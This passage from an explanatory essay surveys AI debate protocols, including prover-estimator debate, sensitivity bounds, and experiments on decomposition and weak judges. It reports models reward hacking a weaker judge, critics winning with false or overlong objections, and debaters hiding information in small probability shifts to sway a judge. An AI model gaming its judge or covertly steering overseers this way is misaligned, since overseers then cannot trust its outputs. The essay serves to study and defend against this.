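*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explores a way for Bob to show that Alice can't answer the questions Alice claims to have answered. If Alice claims to know that a huge number has no factors in certain ranges, Bob can multiply two secret primes and ask a fresh copy of Alice the same kind of question about the product. Because Bob knows the factors, Bob can expose a false answer. But for some problems nobody can easily produce an example along with its solution, and the copy could also say that it doesn't know.

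### Prover-estimator debate

For a computer program, doubly-efficient debate would require Alice to document how and why every piece works, in enough detail to answer every plausible objection in advance. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, wanted to avoid this while still coping with errors that nobody can find. In their protocol, which they first published in 2025, Bob no longer has to find the error:

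1. Alice answers the question, and Bob estimates the probability that the correct answer is yes.
2. Alice splits the claim into sub-claims, and Bob estimates how likely they are to be true, separately and in combination.
3. Alice picks a sub-claim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
4. They continue with that sub-claim in the same way. At the bottom of the tree, the judge compares Bob's last estimate with a human answer.

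Alice also scores points during the debate if Bob's estimates for the sub-claims don't fit the estimate for the claim above them and she correctly predicts the direction of the mismatch.

Suppose that Alice supports a false answer with ten sub-claims. Both debaters know that exactly one is false, but neither can tell which. Bob says that each has a 90% chance of being true and that one of them must be false. These estimates are consistent with rejecting Alice's answer. Alice picks a sub-claim at random and says that 90% is too low. If a person then judges the sub-claim, Alice gains 0.1 points if it is true and loses 0.9 if it is false. The average gain is

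0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

Alice therefore can't profit from an error that Alice can't find either.

But the same method lets a dishonest Bob attack true answers. Suppose all ten sub-claims are true and the answer depends on every one. Bob again says that each has a 90% chance of being true and that one must be false. Each estimate is off by only 0.1, so Alice gains little by correcting it.

The protocol therefore works only for stable decompositions, in which small errors in the sub-claims have a limited effect on the conclusion. A decomposition is ρ-stable if, for every ε, the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of being wrong whenever the answer to each sub-claim has at most an ε chance of being wrong. In the example with ten sub-claims, a 10% chance of error in each is enough to make the conclusion certainly wrong, so ρ must be at least 10.

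If an honest Alice can answer every sub-claim and has a ρ-stable decomposition with *d* levels, Alice's average score is at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1), whatever Bob does. Against a suitable Bob, the average score of any Alice over all questions is at most

(the share of questions Alice answers correctly) / ρ^(*d*+1) + η,

where η is a small error that Bob can reduce by using more computation. Alice therefore scores best by answering correctly. If a true answer has no stable decomposition, Alice may lose despite being honest, but false answers still don't pay. The researchers conclude that the protocol needs stability to be useful but not to be safe.

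The proof's guarantee has several limits. Bob's computation is comparable to Alice's only if Alice splits each claim into very few sub-claims, because the bound on Bob's computation contains the factor *q* × 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of sub-claims. This factor is 128 for two sub-claims and about 11 billion for ten. The proof also constructs Bob by a procedure that needs the correct answers at every step, so nobody can run it. The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists, but training would have to find one. Bob's best strategy may also depend on Alice's. Finally, the guarantee is an average over many questions, so the verdict on any single question can be wrong.

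The first version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which led to an error in the main theorem. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and corrected the error, and joined the paper as co-authors. They then developed a simpler protocol with Jonah Brown-Cohen.

### A majority of 99 papers

Li and colleagues illustrate this protocol with an AI agent that has done a social science project and claims that one of its statistical assumptions is justified. They assume that people would accept the claim if most of the published papers on the subject were correct and supported it. Suppose there are 99 papers on the subject, and Alice says that 66 of them meet both conditions.

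If the claim is false, at most 49 papers qualify, so Alice must be wrong about at least 66 − 49 = 17 of the 66. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random, he has at least a 17 in 66 chance, or about 1 in 4, of choosing one that Alice is wrong about, even if he knows nothing about the papers. A few random checks are likely to expose a lie about the claim.

Now suppose that Alice says only 50 papers qualify. If just one of them doesn't, the claim loses its majority. A random check may then find the error only 1 time in 50, and Bob would have to check all 50 papers to be sure. The protocol lets Bob reject arguments like this one without finding any error in them:

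1. Alice splits the claim into *q* sub-claims and says which are true. These answers must lead to Alice's conclusion under a rule that everyone accepted beforehand, such as a majority vote.
2. Bob calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in the answers. If the sensitivity is above an agreed limit, Alice loses.
3. Otherwise Bob picks a sub-claim at random, using probabilities that come from the same calculation, and they repeat the first two steps with that sub-claim.
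4. After *d* levels, a person answers the question that remains, and Alice wins if Alice gave the same answer.

### Measuring how sensitive an argument is

The researchers measure sensitivity with a quantity from complexity theory called fractional block sensitivity, which they also write as ρ. Call a set of sub-claims a sensitive block if reversing Alice's answers to all of them would reverse the conclusion. When Alice says that 66 papers qualify, any 17 of those papers form a sensitive block. Now give each sub-claim *i* a weight *t*ᵢ, which can be zero but not negative, so that the weights in every sensitive block add up to at least 1. Fractional block sensitivity is the smallest possible total weight:

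ρ = min (*t*₁ + *t*₂ + … + *t*_q), where the weights in every sensitive block sum to at least 1.

In the example, each of the 66 papers gets a weight of 1/17 and the other 33 get zero, so ρ is 66/17, or about 3.9. Li and colleagues give the round figure of 4 for a two-thirds majority.

Bob picks sub-claim *i* with probability *t*ᵢ/ρ, where *t*ᵢ is the sub-claim's weight and ρ is the total weight. If Alice's conclusion is false, correcting all of her wrong answers would reverse it, so the sub-claims with wrong answers form a sensitive block. Their weights add up to at least 1, so Bob picks one of them with probability at least 1/ρ, whatever rule the debaters use to combine the answers.

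The name comes from an equivalent definition, in which ρ is the number of sensitive blocks that fit into the argument if blocks can overlap and count as fractions. With 66 papers and blocks of 17, that number is 66/17, although only three separate blocks fit. This number is also the smallest ρ for which a decomposition is ρ-stable, so the new protocol covers the same class of problems as prover-estimator debate.

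With 99 papers, the sensitivity depends on how large a majority Alice claims:

| Papers Alice says qualify | Fewest Alice must be wrong about if the claim is false | Chance that a random check finds one | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 2% | 50 |
| 55 | 6 | 11% | 9.2 |
| 66 | 17 | 26% | 3.9 |
| 80 | 31 | 39% | 2.6 |
| 99 | 50 | 51% | 2.0 |

The worst case is an argument in which all *q* steps have to hold. Reversing the answer to any single step reverses the conclusion, so each step is a sensitive block by itself and must have a weight of at least 1. The total is therefore at least *q*. Giving each step a weight of exactly 1 is enough under any rule for combining answers, because every sensitive block contains at least one step. So ρ = *q* for this argument, and no rule for combining *q* answers can have a higher ρ.

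Some of the clearest examples of decomposition are therefore the most sensitive. A mathematical proof fails if one step fails, and one false entry makes a company's total wrong. In the company's accounts, the sensitivities of the three levels multiply to 4 × 10 × 25 = 1,000, so random checking almost never finds a single false entry. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest in their paper on prover-estimator debate that debaters could prove mathematical sub-claims in Lean and use debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

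### Several levels

To expose a false answer, Bob has to pick a false sub-claim at every level. With *d* levels, the probability of this is at least 1/ρ^*d*. The whole tree has *q*^*d* leaves. For *q* = 99, ρ = 4 and *d* = 3,

ρ^*d* = 4³ = 64, while *q*^*d* = 99³ = 970,299.

A single debate exposes a false answer at least 1 time in 64, and there is about a 95% probability that at least one of 191 separate debates exposes it. Each debate ends with one question to a person, so people answer 191 questions instead of 970,299. If every step had to hold at all three levels, ρ would be 99 and random checking would save nothing.

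An honest Alice always wins if the decomposition stays within the limit and Alice knows the answers. This is demanding because Alice must answer 99 sub-claims at each level without knowing which one Bob will pick. Alice must also avoid sensitive arguments. If the limit is 4 and 55 papers support the claim, Bob can reject the argument even though the claim is true, unless Alice finds a more stable way to support it. Li and colleagues consider this reasonable, since an argument that depends on uncertain human judgements should not fail because of one mistake.

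The guarantee is stronger than the one for prover-estimator debate in two respects. It holds for each individual question, and honesty is the best strategy for both debaters whatever the opponent does. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable, because neither debater has to adapt to the other's current strategy to play well.

### Why a cleverer protocol would not help

Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do much better without additional assumptions. Suppose an argument has 1,000 leaves that all have to be true, and Bob and the judge together look up the human answers to 30 of them. However they choose, at least one leaf has at most a 3% chance of being looked up. If only that leaf is false, then at least 97% of the time they will see exactly what they would have seen if every leaf were true. The general proof uses the same idea, with errors in a sensitive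 block of leaves that Bob and the judge are unlikely to look up.

Suppose that the sensitivity is at least ρ at each of *d* levels, and that Bob and the judge want to be right with probability at least 1 − ε whether the answer is true or false. The number of human answers they need, *m*, then satisfies

*m* ≥ (1 − 2ε)ρ^*d*.

For ρ^*d* = 64 and ε = 5%, Bob and the judge need at least 58 answers from Alice. The protocol uses 191 debates, but both numbers grow in the same way as ρ and *d* increase. The bound holds even if Bob is honest, the whole tree is visible, and Bob and the judge can ask Alice anything. The proof only counts questions, so it doesn't rely on any unproved assumption about which problems are hard to compute.

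The count includes human answers that Bob predicts without asking anyone, so the bound doesn't contradict doubly-efficient debate, in which the judge may ask only one question. The judge can do so little in that protocol only because Bob has already examined every step, which means 970,299 leaves for the tree with 99 sub-claims and three levels.

The bound requires that the leaves contain different questions and that human judgement is a black box, so that the only way to learn an answer is to look it up. If answers followed a known pattern, one answer could reveal something about many others. Chen and colleagues study an extreme case in which the oracle's answers come from a low-degree polynomial. Two different such polynomials agree at only a few points, so a false set of answers is wrong almost everywhere and the judge can expose it with a single random question. This protocol doesn't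 need a second debater, but it assumes that the AI system can't break certain cryptographic tools.

A database encoded for the purpose may contain such a pattern, but there is no reason to expect one in human judgement. Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could "read the code" of human judgement, as the strongest mathematical methods require. They leave open whether a weaker departure from treating it as a black box would help.

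Sensitivity is also an obstacle without debate. Chen and colleagues can verify an AI system's answer by questioning the system directly if the answer would stay the same when a small share of the human judgements behind it were wrong. They need this condition, or a structured oracle, because Barbara, Chiesa and Guan had already ruled out a general method. If an answer depends on every one of many unpredictable human judgements, a judge facing a single untrusted system has to check them all.

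### How little the judge has to read

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, count only what the judge reads. They consider problems that a circuit can solve. A circuit is a network of gates, each of which combines two bits into one, for example by giving 1 only if both inputs are 1. Suppose that the circuit has *s* gates:

1. Alice writes down the output of every gate.
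2. Bob writes down the number of a gate whose output is wrong, or accepts Alice's result.
3. The judge reads that number, which takes log₂ *s* bits, and then the gate's output and its two inputs, which takes 3 more.

The judge therefore reads at most log₂ *s* + 3 bits. For a circuit with a billion gates, that is about 33 bits, and doubling the size of the circuit adds one more. The same method works for every question that debate can decide with perfect debaters and a fast judge, because Alice and Bob can also debate what the judge would have concluded from reading the whole debate.

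As in doubly-efficient debate, the judge does less work because the debaters do more. Alice has to write down a billion values, and Bob has to check them. Most of the 33 bits give the number of the disputed gate, and the judge only has to decide whether that gate combined two bits correctly. That is easier than almost any question a person would face at the end of a debate about economic policy. The general result also assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, and the researchers ask what would happen with realistic debaters or with questions about human values.

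According to the paper's summary, an input of a million bits needs only about 20 queries. This is the minimum for any problem in which every bit matters, because a judge who inspects 20 bits, choosing each based on those already seen, has only about a million possible places to look. But a circuit can be much larger than its input, and for one with 10¹² gates, the method above requires the judge to inspect about 43 bits.

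### What the proofs take as given

All of the later protocols start with a working decomposition. In Li and colleagues' definitions, correct answers to the sub-claims always lead to the correct answer to the claim above, and a single human answer settles each leaf. The proofs mainly address one of the four senses of "decomposable", whether the debaters can find what they need, and assume the other three.

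In the 99-paper example, the researchers simply assume that people would accept the majority's verdict. Specialists might instead trust the three best papers, or argue that none of the 99 studied a similar enough population. Whether a paper is correct and supports the claim is also a large question that would need its own tree, with sub-claims about how the authors chose their sample, what they measured and whether they left out unwelcome results, and a rule for combining those answers.

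The proofs also treat the human answer at a leaf as correct. If 66 papers share a flaw that people reliably overlook, every random check will support Alice, and Alice counts as right under the theorem's definitions. The 2023 protocol allows for people who disagree with each other, but not for mistakes that nearly everyone makes. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list such mistakes as an open problem.

A theorem about the best strategies also does not show that training will find them. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) points out that earlier work analysed the game for a known judge and largely left out the learning process. It begins to study that process in a cooperative version of debate, with judges who sometimes make mistakes.

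Debaters have some freedom in what they say even when the verdict is correct. In doubly-efficient debate with noisy human answers, the judge accepts any probability close enough to the right one, so a debater can slightly shift each probability it states and still win. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* shows that these shifts can convey information about an unrelated matter, and that the amount of information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. A debater could use this to influence what the judge believes about that matter.

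Whether a real question has a suitable tree depends on the subject. To calculate ρ for an argument about caffeine or a research plan, people would first have to write down the sub-claims, agree on a rule for combining them, and find questions at the bottom of the tree that humans can answer correctly.

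## Experiments in which language models split up questions

The trees in Ought's experiments grew too large for people to finish, but language models can work through trees of that size quickly and cheaply. Experiments with language models can support the claim that models can solve a task in pieces, as amplification requires, or the claim that a judge weaker than the models can check the pieces, as debate requires. Most of the experiments test the first claim and provide little evidence about the second.

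### Early systems

In 2019, Ought used GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to build a system that split questions into simpler ones. The system answered about 30% of Complex Web Questions, a set of questions that each combine several facts.

In 2021, OpenAI trained a model to summarise whole books. The model summarised short passages, then summarised groups of those summaries, and continued until one summary covered the book. People could judge a summary by comparing it with the texts it was based on, without reading the book. The split followed the order of the text, so nobody had to work out how to divide the task.

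Anthropic reported in 2023 that models reasoned more faithfully when they answered each sub-question in a separate context, without seeing the rest of the problem. Reasoning is faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer, and checking unfaithful reasoning reveals little. The models were somewhat less accurate this way than when they reasoned through the whole problem in one context.

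The same year, in "Iterated Decomposition", Ought described a way to improve such systems by hand. Developers read the record of a model's steps, find the one that failed, and improve it, for instance by splitting it further. The method relies on people to recognise a bad step and to find a good decomposition.

### A million moves without an error

The longest chain of small steps comes from Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as a spare. The player moves one disk at a time and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With *D* disks, the shortest solution takes 2^*D* − 1 moves, which is 1,048,575 for 20 disks. In earlier tests, models that wrote out the whole solution by themselves usually managed five or six disks and failed almost every time beyond that.

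*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo et al., 2025) used a new call to a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, for each move in the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. Each call received the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. It returned one move and the resulting position, and the next call received both.

To catch errors, the system asked for the same move several times until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. Suppose that each call is right with probability *p* and that, in the worst case, all wrong answers are the same. If the winner needs a lead of *k* votes and errors are independent, the probability of getting all *s* moves right is

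(1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*)^−*s*.

If one call in 1,000 is wrong, a system that makes a single call per move has practically no chance of completing a million moves. Repeating the call for each move until one answer leads by two votes raises the probability to about 35%, and requiring a lead of three raises it to about 99.9%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, so a much longer task needs few extra votes per move.

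The system also discarded answers that were very long or in the wrong format, because these were more often wrong. Discarding them mattered mainly because some errors were not independent. When the researchers kept such answers, the first two votes were both wrong on more moves than would be expected by chance. One move took 18 rounds of voting, but the system solved the puzzle without error.

Voting works much better for Towers of Hanoi than it did for Ought's film reviews, where the same quotation could mislead most judges. A position in the puzzle contains everything a worker needs to know, and a simple program could check every move. The system didn't use such a program, but the researchers could use the known solution to measure how often each model was wrong.

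The researchers chose the decomposition themselves, making each step one move and putting the strategy in every prompt. They distinguished "insight" (working out how to solve a problem) from "execution" (following the plan) and tested only execution. A short program can solve the puzzle, but they wanted to test whether language models could carry out a very long task reliably.

In preliminary experiments, Meyerson and colleagues also let models propose ways to split a problem and vote on the proposals. They report promising results on multiplying large numbers. They leave open whether some important problems have no suitable decomposition, or have one that would take too much computation to find.

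### When the model chooses the pieces

A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and its answers often get worse well before that limit. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) deals with this by storing the text outside the model. The top-level model sees only basic information about the text, such as its length and first few words. It then writes code to search the text, cut it into pieces, send pieces to other model calls and combine their answers. It decides how to split the task while working on it.

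The researchers tested GPT-5 as the top-level model and the smaller GPT-5 mini for the sub-calls. With one level of recursion, the sub-calls are ordinary model calls. With more levels, the models answering them can also write code and make sub-calls of their own. The table gives the scores out of 100.

| Task | GPT-5 alone | Code, no sub-calls | One level | Three levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a large codebase | 24.0 | 58.0 | 62.0 | 58.0 |
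| Combining facts from 1,000 documents | 0.0 | 88.0 | 91.3 | 92.0 |
| Labelling many entries and combining the labels | 44.0 | 36.0 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| Combining information about pairs of entries | 0.1 | 43.9 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

On the first two tasks, most of the improvement came from letting the model search the text with code, since the text often didn't fit in GPT-5's context window. Sub-calls helped more when the answer depended on almost every entry or pair of entries, because labeling thousands of sentences by meaning is hard to do with code but can be done with a separate model call for each one.

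More recursion sometimes made results worse. Qwen3-Coder, an open model, scored 66 on the codebase questions without sub-calls but 44 with three levels of them. The model often made mistakes in its code, and deeper recursion spread them to the sub-calls. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), a reproduction with two other open models, describes redundant sub-calls, badly formatted answers and very high costs.

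Another test shows how much depends on finding the right decomposition. The problems in LongCoT-mini consist of sub-problems that depend on each other. GPT-5.2 attempted them alone, as a recursive model, and as a recursive model with hints about how to split them up:

| Subject | Alone | Recursive | Recursive with hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 26.0% | 5.6% | 32.0% |
| Computer science | 40.4% | 11.0% | 46.0% |
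| Chemistry | 37.0% | 50.0% | 52.0% |
| Logic | 53.6% | 86.7% | 99.0% |
| Chess | 36.6% | 93.0% | 99.0% |

Without hints, recursion made the model much worse at mathematics and computer science, but recursion with hints did better than the model alone in every subject. Many of these problems therefore had a useful decomposition, but the model often failed to find it unaided. The hints came from researchers who knew how the problems were built, so this kind of help isn't available for questions that no one knows how to split.

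The researchers scored only the final answers. They had no rule for checking each sub-call, so a wrong label could go into the total unnoticed. The results show that models can produce better answers by splitting up questions, but not that a person could find the mistakes in the bad answers.

### One agent or several

An agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser and responding to what it finds. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams of agents on six sets of tasks. It tested 260 combinations of task, model and type of team, and gave teams and single agents equal computing budgets.

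The researchers designed four types of team and set who could talk to whom in each. In the first, the agents worked independently and a final step combined their results. In the second, the agents discussed the task with each other. In the third, a coordinator decided how to divide the work into sub-tasks and combined the results. The fourth had a coordinator too, but also let the agents talk to each other.

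Teams did best on financial analysis. A single agent scored 0.349 on average, and a team with a coordinator scored 0.631, which is 81% higher. One agent could read regulatory news while another searched company filings and a third looked at the effects on operations. These tasks depended little on each other, and a single agent tended to run out of steps before it had covered them all.

Every type of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent at planning in Minecraft. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the six blocks into place and crafted the wall. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to craft. The first two jobs were unnecessary, because looking up a recipe took one step and every agent could see the inventory. The team used much of its budget on messages.

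Across all the tasks, teams were on average 0.3% worse than single agents. On software engineering, where a single agent solved about half of the problems, teams were 2% to 15% worse, although each combination was tested on only 20 problems. The researchers estimate that extra agents tend to stop helping once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time. Models have improved since these tests, so single agents now reach that success rate on more tasks.

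Kim and colleagues attribute the losses in Minecraft to the way each step depends on earlier ones. But steps in Towers of Hanoi also depend on earlier ones, and splitting worked extremely well there. In that experiment, each call passed on the complete position, no call had to coordinate with another, and the system could spend several calls on every move. Kim's teams, by contrast, had to divide a fixed budget between working and communicating.

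Comparing a team with a single agent on equal budgets is useful for deciding how to build an agent, but it is a severe test of factored cognition. The hypothesis allows a tree to do far more work than one person, as long as each piece is small. A team that needed ten times the computation to match a single agent would fail this comparison and still support the hypothesis. The losses do show that a model's first idea about how to divide a task can be bad.

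Some benefits of agent teams may not require separate agents. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) reports that one agent with a library of specialised skills can come close to a team's performance while using much less text. The agent keeps everything in one context, so the result is evidence for specialised instructions rather than for dividing up the work.

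### Checking claims in pieces

Automated fact-checking is closer to what debate needs. Many systems split a claim into sub-claims, have a model check each one against evidence, and combine the verdicts. For example, "The bridge opened in 1932 and was then the longest in the country" can be split into a date and a comparison. But a model given only "It was then the longest in the country" can't tell which bridge or year to look up. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) identifies this loss of context as a risk of splitting claims too finely.

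How much it helps to split a claim depends on the evidence that comes with each sub-claim. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) measures this with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. On one dataset, splitting raised the score by 0.0625 when each sub-claim came with its own evidence, but made almost no difference when every sub-claim came with the same evidence for the whole claim. On another dataset, unreliable sub-claims lowered a version of the score by 0.0672.

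*Reasoning-CV* (2025) points out that fact-checking systems can fail in the same way as the melting ice cube argument, where every part was true but a bad decomposition led to the wrong conclusion.

Some evidence from fact-checking is encouraging for weak judges. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) reports an earlier finding by Hu and colleagues that splitting claims helps weaker verifiers more than stronger ones, because it gives them simpler claims. But in fact-checking, nobody chooses the sub-claims to mislead the verifier, as a dishonest debater would.

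*Hard2Verify* (2025) tests whether checking steps is easier than producing them. Three models wrote solutions to difficult mathematics problems and then judged each step of their own solutions. Measured against human annotators' verdicts, the models were consistently better at judging steps than at getting them right. This supports the idea that a checker can be somewhat less capable than the system it checks, but the experiment did not test this directly, because each model checked its own work.

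Steps can also be harder to check than a finished answer. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) proves this for a standard logic problem, and the seating plan for feuding guests illustrates it. A finished plan is easy to check, but when only ten guests have sat down, checking the plan so far means working out whether the rest can still be seated without a conflict, which may require solving most of the original problem. Seating guests one at a time makes each decision small but doesn't make it easy to check.

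### Debates with a model as judge

Debates between models can test a weaker judge directly. Early results resembled those with people. In Khan and colleagues' debates about stories hidden from the judge, model judges were right 76% of the time, compared with 54% without debate, Quanta Magazine reported. Debate helped less, or not at all, in later experiments where the judge could see all the relevant information.

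*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* examines that harder case. A strong model, the proposer, writes a computer program or solves a visual logic puzzle. A second copy of the model, the critic, agrees or disagrees with the answer and argues for its view. A weaker model sees the problem, the answer and the arguments, and decides whether the answer is correct. The baseline is consultancy, in which the proposer defends its own answer without a critic.

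The researchers used 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. They measured the judge with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect answers. The results for the five pairs of models were:

| Debaters | Judge | Task | Change from consultancy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 |
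| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 |

The last two changes were not statistically significant. The gain for the first pair fell to 7.3 points when the judge received simpler instructions, but remained significant.

Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked what the critic said. In the two pairs without a gain, the critic was no better than the judge alone, and the judge checked less once a critic was present. In a reviewed sample of correct verdicts by gpt-oss-20B, the judge had done its own checking in 67% to 82% of those under consultancy but only 16% to 31% of those in debates, where it tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead.

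A good critic can make checking much easier. If a program is wrong, the critic can give an input on which it fails, and the judge only has to work through that case. But no single case can prove a program correct, so the judge has to decide whether the critic would have found a fault if there were one.

The debates did not split the dispute any further. Removing the later rounds, in which both sides could reply, made no measurable difference, so nearly all the benefit came from one critique. The researchers hope that debate can turn vague judgements into smaller claims that a judge can assess, but say their results don't establish this. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a later version that adds mathematics, concludes that debate helps when the judge is above a certain level of ability.

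Models may also be poor substitutes for human judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, people's accuracy on little-known scientific topics rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read debates between copies of Claude Opus 4.5. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though the drop was not quite statistically significant. The models answered most questions correctly before the debates, so they had less room to improve than people did.

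Evidence about fuzzier work is scarce. In *Does Multi-Agent Debate Improve AI Feedback on Research Papers?*, Havránek and Iršová (2026) asked researchers to rank three AI reports on their own work by usefulness, for a total of 44 economics papers. The study's answer to the question in its title is "probably not". Because the people ranking the reports were experts on the papers, the experiment tested the quality of the feedback, not whether debate helps someone who knows less.

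### Training with a critic

The case for debate is about training, in which a model has thousands of chances to discover what fools the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash to solve competition mathematics problems. The judge that gave the rewards was a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which was not trained. In the baseline, the judge saw only the solution. In debate, it also saw a critique, and the stronger model was trained both to write solutions that won the debate and to write critiques that defeated solutions.

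In the baseline, the judge gave higher and higher rewards while the solutions became less accurate, because the model learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7% with a critic, compared with 72.6% without one and 77.3% when training used the correct answers. The critic therefore recovered about 45% of the accuracy lost by using the weaker judge. More importantly, accuracy with the critic did not fall after the peak, which matters because developers who don't know the right answers can't tell when to stop training.

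The result depended on limiting each critique to 150 words. In early runs without a limit, the critiques kept getting longer and won almost every time, whether or not the solution was wrong. Kenton and colleagues think critics will usually learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. They also report that in a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, accuracy rose while critics learned to win with false objections. But a short limit can stop an honest critic from explaining a complicated error, as happened with the 250-character limit in the physics debates.

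This is the strongest evidence so far that an opponent can protect a weaker judge during training, but the gap in ability was small. The judge could solve about 67% of the problems itself, and the trained model reached about 75%. The judge only had to decide whether the final answer was right, and the debate never broke the solution into a tree. When the researchers weakened the judge further, adding a round in which the solver could reply to the critic helped compensate, but they did not test the many rounds of narrowing that a large argument would require.

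### A test of prover-estimator debate

*When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) describes its experiment as the first full test of prover-estimator debate with trained language models. Unlike in the debates with a single critique, Alice repeatedly splits claims and Bob estimates their probabilities, so the protocol depends directly on factored cognition.

The researchers used multiple-choice questions about long stories from QuALITY, the dataset also used in the debates with human judges. Both debaters began as copies of the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, a very small model. Two larger models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, checked the last sub-claim in place of a human. Bob was trained to minimise the Brier score, the squared difference between his stated probability and the truth (1 for true, 0 for false). Stating 0.5 gives a score of 0.25 whether the sub-claim is true or false. Alice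 was rewarded for finding sub-claims that Bob had misjudged and for splitting claims in ways that led to the right answer.

Neither debater learned much. Bob's accuracy stayed around 60%, and Alice's average reward was mostly negative. Alice's behaviour hardly changed from the original model's. Versions with three and eight billion parameters showed no clear improvement either.

The trees of sub-claims were often poor. In a sample debate by the three-billion-parameter model, Alice's first sub-claim did not properly represent the original claim, and the next had little to do with the first. Bob's estimates stayed close to 50% at every level, even though Bob could read the story. If the sub-claims have no clear connection to the claim above them, a correct judgment of the last one is not evidence about the answer.

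Guan and Hou do not think this refutes the protocol. They argue that incentives that are good in theory may not give a model a signal it can learn from in practice. Their experiment can't separate this explanation from the simpler one that the models were too weak, since they also list small models, limited computing power and shallow trees as limitations. The models checking the final sub-claims were also much more capable than the debaters, which is the reverse of the situation debate is meant for. The researchers did not test obfuscated arguments, the problem the protocol was designed to solve.

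They suggest first making sure that the verdicts on the final sub-claims are consistent, for instance by using sub-claims that a program can check. Researchers would then collect Alice's decompositions, keep only sub-claims that follow logically from the claim above, and train Bob on these until the estimates are reliable. The debaters would train against each other only after that. Researchers could also restrict Alice to a few forms of sub-claim, such as "this passage contains this quotation" or "this sentence contradicts that one". For a story, a person can specify these forms in advance and check each sub-claim against the text.

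## What companies and large mathematical projects show about dividing up thought

Companies divided up cognitive work long before anyone tried it with language models, and they can make a lot of money by doing it well. In 2022, John Wentworth argued that their record already answers the question Ought had been investigating. He wrote that companies mostly fail to divide cognitive work well, so researchers should expect HCH and debate to fail too.

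Wentworth called his essay an uncharitable rant. It was meant to convey his intuitions, and he said his considered views were usually kinder. Several researchers replied in more detail, and much of their disagreement was about how closely HCH resembles a real organisation.

### Lawyers, engineers and bureaucracies

Wentworth described HCH as an infinite bureaucracy. He argued that most real bureaucrats are decent people who try to help, but that bureaucracies are still incompetent because good coordination is scarce. He compared debate to an extremely long jury trial and sarcastically praised juries as reliable. He imagined a defender of debate replying that the lawyers in this trial would be superintelligent and would show the jury the holes in each other's arguments. He evidently found this reply absurd and did not answer it, so his essay contains much less argument against debate than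 against HCH.

His more detailed examples were about "sandwiching", a type of experiment proposed by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. A language model with expert knowledge works with a person who lacks the expertise to solve a problem, and together they try to do as well as an expert would. Wentworth thought one could already tell from ordinary business how such experiments would turn out. A business owner knows what a contract should achieve but relies on a lawyer, who doesn't know the business, to write it. He expected an owner who was also an expert in contract law to produce a much better contract than the two of them together. He had seen the same thing at technology companies, where a product designer who could also program did far better than a designer working with an engineer. Companies have long had strong incentives to solve this problem, but he saw no good general solution.

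Wentworth also cited Relay, Ought's programming experiment with ten-minute turns. A participant had told him that teams made little progress until one person ignored the notes and solved the whole problem alone. Wentworth thought that anyone who had worked at a company would have expected this.

Rohin Shah had also expected this, but drew a different conclusion. Before anyone played, he predicted that a team would need more than 50 times as long as he would on one hard problem, or over 1,500 turns, because explaining a solution is difficult even between two copies of the same person. He thought a problem that takes one person 45 minutes was much more feasible. Looking back, he said he would have been significantly more optimistic about 30-minute turns. If he is right, Relay's failure is stronger evidence against ten-minute turns than against dividing up work in general.

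An engineer in the discussion said that ten people can design a better device than any one of them, but only if they constantly explain things to each other until they all understand much of the whole task. They need this shared context because abstractions are "leaky", meaning that a simplified description of one part leaves out details that matter elsewhere. In a previous job, the engineer had worked on algorithms, read the specifications of lasers and chips, and worked out what users needed, without being the best person at any of these. Sometimes the best solution to a problem with the laser was to change the algorithm. Someone who was asked only "How do we fix the laser?" would not have thought of that. The engineer expected the project to collapse if 100 people each spent a tenth as much time on it.

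### Shared goals and free labour

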